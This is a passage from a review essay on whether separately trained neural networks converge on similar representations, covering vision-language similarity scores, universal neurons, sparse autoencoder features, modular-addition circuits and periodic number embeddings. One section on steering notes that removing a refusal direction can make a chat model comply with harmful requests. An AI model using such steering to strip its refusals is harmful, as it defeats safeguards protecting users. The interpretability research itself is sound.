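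Shi and colleagues largely confirmed what Koepke and colleagues had measured on larger collections. Koepke and colleagues had switched from Wikipedia to another web collection to reach 15 million images, whereas Shi and colleagues used sets of 256 to 16,384 images from a single source. At *k* = 10, the typical score between vision and language models still fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew, so the score can fall without a change of source.

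Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale, much as Koepke and colleagues had. But scale alone doesn't explain why the drop varies so much between pairs of models. Based on the slopes Shi and colleagues report, each doubling of the collection lowers the score by about a third for a vision model and a language model, by 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two Pythia models trained from different seeds. If the models agreed only by chance, the score would halve. Unlike the two Pythia models, the vision and language models mostly don't agree on fine detail.

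Shi and colleagues also checked whether the models put the distances in the same order and differed only in their sizes, as they would if one model compressed all the long distances. Allowing for any such distortion explained about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy, beyond what a simple rescaling already explained. The models therefore differ in which items they place further apart.

### From likeness to use

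All these scores compare arrangements, but two networks could have similar arrangements and use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how networks use their representations. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the model's representation that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. For an image classifier, it does the same for each category. The directions from vision and language models mostly matched after a single rotation, which the researchers fitted on only some of the words.

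They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed the model's answer about which object was in that region, but not its answers about the rest of the image. The result is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that one model can use a direction learned by another. But a model that answers questions about images has also learned from a lot of text, so its training differs less from a language model's than a pure vision model's does. And because a word such as "dog" names a category, it is evidence of agreement about categories, which the other studies also find.

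### What Isola and Efros disagree about

Phillip Isola of MIT wrote the 2024 paper with Huh, and Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, is one of Koepke's co-authors. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements openly.

Isola argues in his paper with Huh that larger models and more varied training bring networks closer to a single shared representation. Efros and his colleagues prefer a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists of differences in temperature, and a bat's of echoes. By analogy, vision and language models would have overlapping worlds that agree on broad categories but differ in detail. A score comparing two models would then measure how well one model's representations can be translated into the other's, rather than how close both are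 to a common representation.

According to Koepke and colleagues, supporters of training on text alone have cited the Platonic hypothesis in their favor, reasoning that if every kind of data leads to the same representation, one may as well use the most convenient kind. Huh and colleagues instead concluded that images should help to train language models and text should help to train vision models.

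The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what it means. Isola and his co-authors expected that missing information would limit how closely models match, but left open whether the limit matters in practice. Koepke and colleagues measured it and found that it does, at least for present models. They can't rule out that much better vision and language models would eventually agree on finer details, but their results give little reason to expect it.

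### Language models compared with each other

Language models agree with each other much more closely than with vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models from different families ordered descriptions of images within the same category, and found rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. These models agree even on the fine detail where language and vision models differ.

Comparing large language models is a weaker test of different data than it looks, because they learn from overlapping collections of web text. Models of different human languages are a better test. Huh and colleagues describe work by Moschella and colleagues, who combined an encoder trained on one language, such as English, with a decoder trained on another, such as French, without training a map between them. They represented each input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference items, called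 anchors. If the two models arrange inputs alike, these similarities are nearly the same in both.

Using anchors still requires knowing which items correspond. Jha and colleagues (2025) worked on the harder problem of translating between embedding spaces without any paired examples. In this setting, one has a set of vectors from each model but doesn't know which vectors encode the same text. Their method trains one map from the first space to the second and another map back, so that a vector sent through both returns to where it started. This condition, called cycle consistency, isn't sufficient because any reversible scrambling would satisfy it, so the translated vectors must also look like typical vectors of the second model.

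Success at this would be better evidence of similar geometry than a successful map fitted on pairs, because the shapes of the two sets of vectors would have to be distinctive enough, and alike enough, to show which parts correspond. Koepke and colleagues warn that results of this general kind come from restricted settings and don't extend to realistic mixtures of images and text. Their example is a study that matched images with text on collections of only 100 categories, so the warning applies less directly to translation between two text models.

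### When agreement appears, and for which inputs

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) helps explain why separately trained vision networks come to represent inputs alike. It compares networks at different layers and stages of training, and on unfamiliar images. Most of its comparisons are between networks trained on the same dataset, so it doesn't directly test the effect of different data.

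Agreement was highest in the early layers, which detect edges and contrast, and declined in the deeper ones. This held both for networks that differed only in their random seed and for networks of different designs. A rotation aligned two networks nearly as well as an unrestricted linear map did, so they differed mostly in orientation.

In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, individual units often matched too. Kapoor and colleagues paired the units of two networks, then randomly rotated one network's representation and paired them again. For one convolutional design trained on ImageNet, the rotation lowered the highest score of any layer from 0.72 to 0.58. The networks had therefore learned some of the same individual units as well as the same overall geometry. Vision transformers did not show this, and their units varied from one training run to the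 next.

Nearly all of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before the networks had become good at their task. Kapoor and colleagues infer that it comes mostly from the statistics of the images and the design of the networks, rather than from solving the task. In convergent evolution, by contrast, a trait is supposed to converge because it solves a problem.

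They also tested the networks on 17 collections of images unlike those used in training. The early layers still agreed closely, but the deeper layers diverged, and the divergence grew as the images became less like the training data. Some of the similarity between deep layers therefore depends on the kind of images they learned from, as one would expect if networks partly learn patterns specific to a dataset.

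### What the likeness amounts to

Researchers on both sides accept that vision models and language models agree on broad categories far more than by chance. When an input's neighbours are defined as the closest 1% or so of the collection, the agreement score is well above its baseline and stays there as the collection grows. Few researchers would now claim that current models agree on the finer order within those categories, or on exact distances. They still dispute whether the whole arrangement becomes more alike as models improve, and the answer depends on which layer is compared, how the score is calibrated and how the data are prepared.

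Even a perfect match between two models would not establish what their internal states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs, dogs and badly lit horses, or a pattern of light that both produce. Two models could share that state, including its errors, and score highly for similarity. Landau and Keren argue that to determine what the state represents, one would also have to know how later parts of the model use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

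Their objection counts against the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality, but not against the narrower claim that separately trained models have come to arrange inputs alike. The first step of the comparison with evolution requires only the narrower claim. For text and images, though, the shared trait is the sorting of things into broad kinds. Nobody has yet found a match between a language model and a vision model as exact as the one between the lenses of squid and fish.

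## Do separately trained transformers share features and circuits?

Squid and fish lenses focus light in much the same way but consist of different proteins. Two networks could likewise arrange inputs in similar ways but divide the work differently among their units, or reach the same answer by different steps. To look for such differences, researchers have compared single neurons, features and, in very small networks, whole circuits.

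### Matching neurons one by one

In 2015, Li and colleagues recorded the activity of each unit in their four image networks on the same ImageNet pictures. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most closely. Some pairs correlated almost perfectly, but 17% of the units in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

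The matches were often much worse when every unit had to have its own partner. Li and colleagues suspected that the networks were using different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, strict pairing leaves the sixth with an unrelated partner. They tried to predict each unit's activation from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, two or three units were usually enough to predict a unit nearly as well as all 256 could. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

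Neurons in transformers match even less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They kept the design and data the same to get a rough upper limit on how similar less closely related models could be. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and, for every neuron in the first, found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other four.

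As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of them, much like the random rotation that Kapoor and colleagues applied to image networks. Their measure was

excess correlation = best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures,

averaged over the four other models. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they admitted that no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

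The few universal neurons are also unusual in that they are inactive most of the time but occasionally very active, and most have a clear meaning. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. Others track a token's position in the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that such neurons appear early. More than 80% of them were still universal at later stages, and switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

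### Features from sparse autoencoders

A neuron may have no match simply because it is the wrong thing to compare. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and two networks could encode the same features while distributing them differently among their neurons. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the vectors from one layer of a language model. It turns each vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activities,

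*f* = σ(*xW* + *b*),

and then tries to rebuild the vector as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*,

where each *d* is a direction that stands for one feature, and *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions are all learned. Here σ sets negative values to zero or keeps only the largest ones. The autoencoder has to rebuild the vector accurately with only a few features active at a time. A token in a French recipe, for example, might come out as a strong "French" feature plus a weaker "food" feature, with nearly all the others at zero.

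Researchers can then match features across models by their activity on the same text, as with neurons. Lan and colleagues have reported that such features recur across language models. But the match also depends on the autoencoder trained on each model, and autoencoders are unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of the same model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Even a perfect copy of a model could therefore score poorly, so a low match between two language models is hard to interpret without knowing how well autoencoders trained on the same model match each other. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent features than the newer type that keeps only the largest activities.

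Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's representations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of the mismatch. Features that reappear from one autoencoder to the next carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the next token. The features that don't reappear mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording, and removing any one of them has little effect. They also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions each time. For example, two autoencoders might cover the same plane with pairs of directions at different angles, so that none of the directions match. Li and colleagues had found much the same with groups of units in image networks.

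### Same sums, different circuits

Large language models have too many circuits to compare in full, so researchers have turned to tiny networks trained on a single task. A common task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learn for this task. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the number *a* sits at an angle of 30*a* degrees from the top. Its coordinates are the cosine of that angle (its height) and the sine (its distance to the right of the centre).

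The Clock algorithm adds the two angles:

1. It places 9 at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5).
2. It multiplies the coordinates according to the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum. The new height is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new distance to the right is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. This point is at 60°, or 2 o'clock.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The answer 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

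The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead:

1. It places 9 and 5 at the same points as before.
2. It takes their midpoint, (−0.43, −0.25), which is halfway from the centre to 7 o'clock.
3. It works out which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. Here the line runs from 7 o'clock to 1 o'clock, because 7 + 7 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. For each possible answer, the algorithm takes the midpoint's distance from the centre along that answer's line and subtracts its distance to the side of the line. The answer 2 scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, 3 scores 0.48 − 0.13 = 0.35, and 8, whose line is at right angles to the first, scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

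The lines cross the circle like cuts in a pizza. Both algorithms give the right answer. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values.

The Pizza algorithm also has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Its score for the right answer equals the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart. The numbers 4 and 10 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and gives no information about their sum. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each. With an odd number of positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite on any of the circles.

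Two networks could thus have the same accuracy and the same circular embeddings but use different circuits. A similarity score for the embeddings would not reveal the difference. One way to detect it is to check whether a network's confidence falls as the two numbers move apart. According to Zhong and colleagues, small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can determine which algorithm it learns, and some networks run several algorithms in parallel.

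Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on a wider range of operations, including ways of reordering a set of objects. They proposed that the networks use one general algorithm for all of them, built from a limited set of components determined by the mathematics of each operation. For modular addition, the components are the circles with their different spacings. The networks used components from this set, but which ones they used and the order in which they learned them varied between runs. Both Chughtai and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as "mixed evidence" for universality.

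These networks are small and their task is narrow, so the results may not apply to language models. The results still disprove the strongest claim, that training on the same task always produces the same circuit.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If separately trained transformers share features, researchers may not have to study each model from scratch. Suppose they have found the direction in one chat model that makes it refuse harmful requests. Adding this direction to the model's vectors as it writes, which is called steering, can make it refuse harmless requests too, and removing it can make the model comply with harmful ones. If other models share the feature, the same direction should work in them.

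Since each model has its own coordinates, researchers first run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map from the first model's vectors to the second's. They then apply the map to a direction from the first model and test the resulting direction in the second.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for 11 chat models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Besides the refusal direction, they carried over a direction that picks out correct answers and a probe that separates positive from negative reviews. They measured success as

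recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of the model's own tool − effect of no tool).

| Tool | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Map with relevant prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, recovery | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness direction on science questions, recovery | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness direction on questions that invite false answers, recovery | 77% | 98% |
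| Review probe, accuracy (the model's own: 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Recovery depended heavily on the texts used to fit the map. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise it from 54% to 102%, while a map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%. Model size mattered little, and a direction from a model with 1 billion parameters worked as well in a model with 70 billion as the larger model's own direction did.

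Armstrong and colleagues take the success with refusal as evidence that the models share a mechanism. The 102% figure is weaker evidence for this than the 54% figure, because the map behind the 54% was fitted without harmful prompts. A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average vector for harmful prompts and its average vector for harmless ones. A map fitted on both kinds of prompt is trained to match the second model's vectors for them, so if it fits well, it will reproduce that difference almost automatically. The control that passed a random direction through a map doesn't address this problem, because it used only the map fitted on ordinary questions.

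Armstrong and colleagues point out that transferring a refusal direction to a second model doesn't save any labelling either. Building the direction in that model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97% of the effect. Transfer does save labelling for the other tools, which otherwise need labelled examples.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a stricter test, fitting their maps only on neutral text. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment among three models from different families, for 12 combinations of concept and model pair. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations.

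Part of the gap exists because the models' own probes were nearly perfect, so a carried probe could become noticeably less sharp and still score well. After adjusting for this, the probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and still did better than steering in 9 of the 12 combinations. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering. Sadeghi and Becker had set thresholds in advance for calling a feature shared, and 9 of the 12 combinations were inconclusive by those thresholds. Still, two models may be more alike in how a property can be detected than in how it can be changed, and a successful probe alone is poor evidence that a steering direction will carry over.

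*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also looks at the side effects of steering. For example, pushing a model towards the word "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". For 56 pairings of language models from different families, the study fitted one rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Directions carried from one model to the other by the rotation had side effects that correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own directions. These correlations were 92% of what the best unrestricted linear map achieved, so the models' directions for words differ largely by a rotation.

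Other attempts to transfer directions between models have been less successful. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Syed, who transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses an experiment by Agarwal with 20 pairings of five models. Steering with a transferred direction had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the model's own direction and 65.7% for a baseline. The transferred direction's advantage was not statistically significant, and even the model's own direction improved little on the high baseline, so there was little effect to transfer.

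### Which features recur?

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred whole sparse autoencoders between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, trained on the same data, and compared structural features with semantic ones. To tell the two types apart, they had another language model rewrite sentences with different content but the same structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. The rest, such as one for food, counted as semantic.

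Chen and colleagues compared two GPT-2 models and found that structural features transferred fairly consistently between them, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that the larger model uses much of its extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings, while basic language processing stays similar. They also took directions that make one Gemma model reply in a given language and applied them to another. The results also varied, with the directions working well for some languages but hardly at all for others. They generally worked better for more common languages.

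A feature transferred from one model to another sometimes keeps its original function and gains a new one. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head, one of the parallel units that perform attention. When Chen and colleagues transferred it to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head, but it also switched on another, an effect they found somewhat mysterious.

Features useful for almost any text, such as those for punctuation, position and common word patterns, seem to recur most reliably, along with some broad concepts. Features for rare details and highly specific meanings vary more between training runs, as do most individual neurons. This difference could partly come from how features are measured, since the autoencoder and the map both have more examples of common features to learn from.

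How much two models appear to share also depends on how strictly their parts have to match. If each neuron must match a single neuron in the other model, about 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a match, even between models that differ only in their random seed. Matching small groups of units finds more in common, as it did in the early layers of image networks. A linear map lets any direction in one model correspond to any mixture of directions in the other, and a tool transferred through the map can work almost as well as one built for the second model. These results are compatible because two models can have the same information in directions that a linear map can align but divide it differently among their neurons.

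A researcher who wants to reuse a probe on another model needs only a linear map between the two models' representations. The periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues hoped for would require a closer match, with the same individual features appearing across many models. Current autoencoders can't reliably test for this, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model don't find the same set of features.

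## Why do so many language models represent numbers with the same periods?

Numbers are easier to study than features in general because researchers know in advance what to look for. Every whole number is odd or even and has a last digit, so researchers can check whether a model's embeddings reflect these properties without first using an autoencoder to find features. Fu and colleagues apply the term "convergent evolution" most directly to numbers, whose representations have periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many different models. Their experiments suggest that these periods have a less interesting cause than the comparison with eyes implies. Fu and colleagues also found a second similarity, shared by fewer models, that is closer to convergent evolution in biology.

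### Finding a cycle in a list of embeddings

Each coordinate of a model's embeddings has a value for every whole number from 0 to 999. One way to test these values for a cycle with a period of 10 is to multiply each by the height of a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, then add up the products. The total is large if the values tend to be high where the wave is high and low where it is low. If the values are unrelated to the wave, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. Doing this for waves of every period and combining the results for all coordinates gives the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings.

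In symbols, if *e*(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n* and there are *N* numbers,

*F*_ν = (1/√*N*) Σ *e*(*n*) exp(−2πiν*n*),

where the sum runs from *n* = 0 to *N* − 1. The frequency ν is the number of cycles per step, so a period of 10 has a frequency of 0.1. The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, which allows the test to find a cycle wherever it starts. The squared length ‖*F*_ν‖² is the power at that frequency, and a peak is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

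A cycle doesn't have to be a smooth wave. A coordinate that jumps at every multiple of 5 and stays flat in between has power at a period of 5 and also at 2.5. The total power for a period *T* therefore includes these extra waves:

Φ_T = ‖*F*_1/T‖² + ‖*F*_2/T‖² + … + ‖*F*_(T−1)/T‖².

### Where the peaks appear

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, and similar patterns in other pretrained models. They showed that GPT-2-XL uses such waves to add. For 15 + 93, it combines slow waves, which favour answers near 108, with fast waves, which favour even numbers or numbers ending in 8. After extra training on addition, the model got 99.7% of sums right, but accuracy fell to 27% when the researchers removed the fast waves from the outputs of its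 layers.

Fu and colleagues also found the peaks outside transformers, in Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, which process text differently, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that their number embeddings all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The similarities among number embeddings also matched better across models than those among 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, so the agreement isn't just a general similarity between vocabularies.

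The wave pattern is not quite universal. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B hardly resemble it. That model still gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model evidently doesn't need clear waves in its embeddings to add well. The much smaller OLMo 2 1B fits the pattern better but gets 22% wrong.

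The most important result comes from the training text alone. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in the text and computed the spectrum of the counts. The spectrum has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as the models' number representations do.

Many language models represent numbers with the same periods because of how people use numbers. *On round numbers*, a study of Dutch, English, German and French texts, found that a number's frequency depends heavily on its size and on how round it is. Roundness depends on three properties, "10-ness", "2-ness" and "5-ness", which the study attributes to a preference for base numbers and for doubling and halving quantities. *Large scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* also reports that round numbers are more frequent than other numbers of similar size. If writers use 40 and 50 more often than 43 or 47, and do the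 same in every stretch of ten, the frequencies will rise and fall with a period of ten.

### Why a peak is not enough

The peaks can't show that a model has learned anything about odd and even numbers or last digits, because even a list of counts has them. Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of convergence. Spectral convergence means that different models have the same peaks. Geometric convergence means that the embeddings are arranged so that a linear probe can read a number's remainder after division by *T*. For *T* = 2, the remainder shows whether the number is odd or even, and for *T* = 10, it is the last digit.

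They prove that the first kind is necessary for the second but doesn't guarantee it. If Φ_T, the power at period *T*, is zero, a linear probe can't read the remainder any better than by guessing. But for any *T*, one can construct embeddings with arbitrarily high power at that period from which no linear classifier can do noticeably better than guessing.

The first half of this theorem needs a small qualification. When Φ_T is zero, the groups of numbers with each remainder all have the same average embedding, so logistic regression, the kind of probe that Fu and colleagues used, learns nothing. But a hand-picked cut-off can still beat guessing if the groups are spread unevenly around that average.

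A small version of their construction shows how the second half works. Give each number from 0 to 7 an embedding with a single coordinate,

*e*(*n*) = *A*(*n* mod 2) + *B*⌊*n*/2⌋,

where *n* mod 2 is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and ⌊*n*/2⌋ is half of *n*, rounded down. *A* sets the gap between odd and even, while *B* sets how fast the values grow as one counts up. With *A* = 1, two choices of *B* give very different results.

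| | Even numbers (0, 2, 4, 6) | Odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7) | Gap between averages | Best single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1 | 8 of 8 correct |
| *B* = 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 5 of 8 correct |

The power at period 2 is the same in both rows, Φ₂ = 2, because it depends only on the gap between the averages. In general,

Tr(*S*_B) = Φ_T / *N*,

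where Tr(*S*_B) is the variance of the group averages, here 2/8 = 0.25. The spread within each group is what changes. Its variance is 0.0125 in the first row and 1.25 in the second, where the odd and even numbers overlap. With *B* = 1 and 1,000 numbers instead of 8, the best cut-off is right only 50.1% of the time.

Raw number counts fail for much the same reason, with roundness corresponding to *A* and size to *B*. A round number is more common than its neighbours, but small numbers are so much more common than large ones that a number's count is a poor guide to its last digit.

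In this one-coordinate example, the spread within groups would at least show up elsewhere in the spectrum. Real embeddings have many coordinates, and the spectrum adds up the power across all of them. It doesn't show whether the cycle runs in the same direction as the embeddings' other variation, which would drown it, or in a direction of its own. Fu and colleagues measure this with

max over *v* of (*v*ᵀ*S*_B*v*) / (*v*ᵀ*S*_W*v*),

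the highest ratio of between-group to within-group variance along any direction *v*, where *S*_W describes the spread within groups.

Fu and colleagues found the problem in an LSTM, a network design from 1997 that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but its ratio was about a hundred times smaller and its probe did no better than chance. Within each group, the variance of the LSTM's embeddings was 8,569 times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest. With variance this uneven, their bounds allow the ratio to vary by a factor of about 77,000 for the same power. In such a case, the spectrum alone is almost useless for predicting what a probe can read.

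### What a model has to learn from text

Fu and colleagues next changed one training condition at a time. Their models had around 300 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token.

They scored the probes by Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*).

A kappa of 0% means accuracy no better than chance, and 100% means perfect accuracy. Random guessing gets the last digit right 10% of the time, so a kappa of 85.4% means an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.854, or about 87%.

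The first set of experiments used the same transformer throughout and changed the text or how much of it the model could process at once.

| Condition | Kappa for the last digit (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 | 79% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 | 58% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 | 51% |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 75% |
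| Text cut into pieces of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 57% |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 36% |
| Every number redrawn at random | About 0 | About 10% |

In the last condition, "There are 365 days in a year" might become "There are 12 days in a year". Each number keeps its overall frequency but loses any connection with the words and numbers around it. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 were nearly the same as before, but the last digit became unreadable. Number frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but not to make the model arrange numbers by their last digits.

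The swap keeps runs of numbers together but moves them into different texts, so a series such as 10, 20, 30 might appear in a recipe instead of a price list. Kappa was 28.8% when the model could learn only from how numbers follow one another, 45.0% when it could learn only from the words around each number, and 85.4% when it could learn from both. Each source therefore seems to provide information that the other lacks.

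Fu and colleagues didn't identify which words matter. Expressions of approximation are plausible candidates, since *On round numbers* defines roundness by how often a number appears in them. If 40, 50 and 60 often follow "about" in the training text, a model could learn to represent them with a shared feature. That would help it group numbers ending in 0, but it would need other clues to distinguish 43 from 47.

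The probes did well only for some divisors. In the original model, kappa was 96.1% for odd versus even, 63.5% for division by 5, 34.9% for division by 4, and close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. The remainder after division by 5 is harder to read than the last digit, although the last digit determines it. This is probably because a linear probe for 5 has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same group, even if the model represents them far apart.

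The second set of experiments used the same text but varied the network and the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Besides the transformer, Fu and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer designs that carry a running summary of the text. With an optimizer called Muon, kappa for the last digit was 85.4% for the transformer, 77.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 76.7% for Mamba-2. With the more common AdamW, the figures were 72.1%, 69.7% and 80.1%, so Muon gave higher values for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, and AdamW gave a higher value for Mamba-2.

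The LSTM stayed near chance whether it had 4 layers or 12. Fu and colleagues then added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and kappa rose to 85% for odd and even and 39% for the last digit. They don't explain why this helps, though residual connections give the training signal a more direct route back to the embeddings. A network with the wrong design may thus not develop a trait even when its environment contains all the information for it, much as *Nautilus* has no lens in its eye though it lives in the same sea as squid.

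Failures like the LSTM's seem to be rare among large pretrained models. Fu and colleagues probed eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, and kappa was at least 98% in all of them for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The models differed widely for other divisors. The probes couldn't recover the remainder for 7 in most of them, but in DeepSeek-V3, the largest, kappa reached 84.4% for 7 and 92.0% for 9. People's preference for round numbers is unlikely to produce cycles of 7 or 9, so DeepSeek-V3 has probably learned something about numbers that the frequencies don't contain.

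Fu and colleagues also trained some of their small models further on long additions. The model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. They take this as evidence that a better arrangement of numbers helps with arithmetic. That may be right, but the second model had never seen a number in a sensible context, so it lacked far more than a good arrangement of last digits. Kadlčík and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They found four numbers whose embeddings in Llama 3 1B didn't fit the wave pattern and adjusted those embeddings to fit it. Errors on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

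### Why word statistics can produce a circle

The experiments show that the arrangement of numbers depends on which words and numbers occur together, but they don't explain how these statistics produce a geometric shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) works this out mathematically for a related case, the months of the year. Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January.

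Karkada and colleagues start with simple word-embedding methods, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. If *P*_ij is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, and *P*_i and *P*_j are their separate probabilities, the strength of their association is roughly

*M*_ij = log( *P*_ij / (*P*_i*P*_j) ).

The association between two words is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The method fits embeddings so that their dot products match these associations as closely as possible.

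In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January is about as closely tied to March as June is to August. Moving every month forward by one would therefore leave the table of associations nearly unchanged, a property called translation symmetry. The patterns that fit such a table best are waves, because shifting a wave along the calendar only changes where it starts. For month *m*, the embedding's main coordinates come out as

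*a*₁cos(2π*m*/12), *a*₁sin(2π*m*/12), *a*₂cos(4π*m*/12), *a*₂sin(4π*m*/12), …

The sizes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on depend on how the association fades with time. In real text, it fades roughly exponentially, which makes the slowest wave the largest. The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples.

The same reasoning predicts an open curve for years, because years don't repeat. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years break the symmetry.

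Karkada and colleagues also erased the associations between months, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so the months can be placed by their relations to those words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were no help. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, only 144 of the 625 million associations were erased, and mathematically, so small a change can't disturb patterns that a large part of the vocabulary supports.

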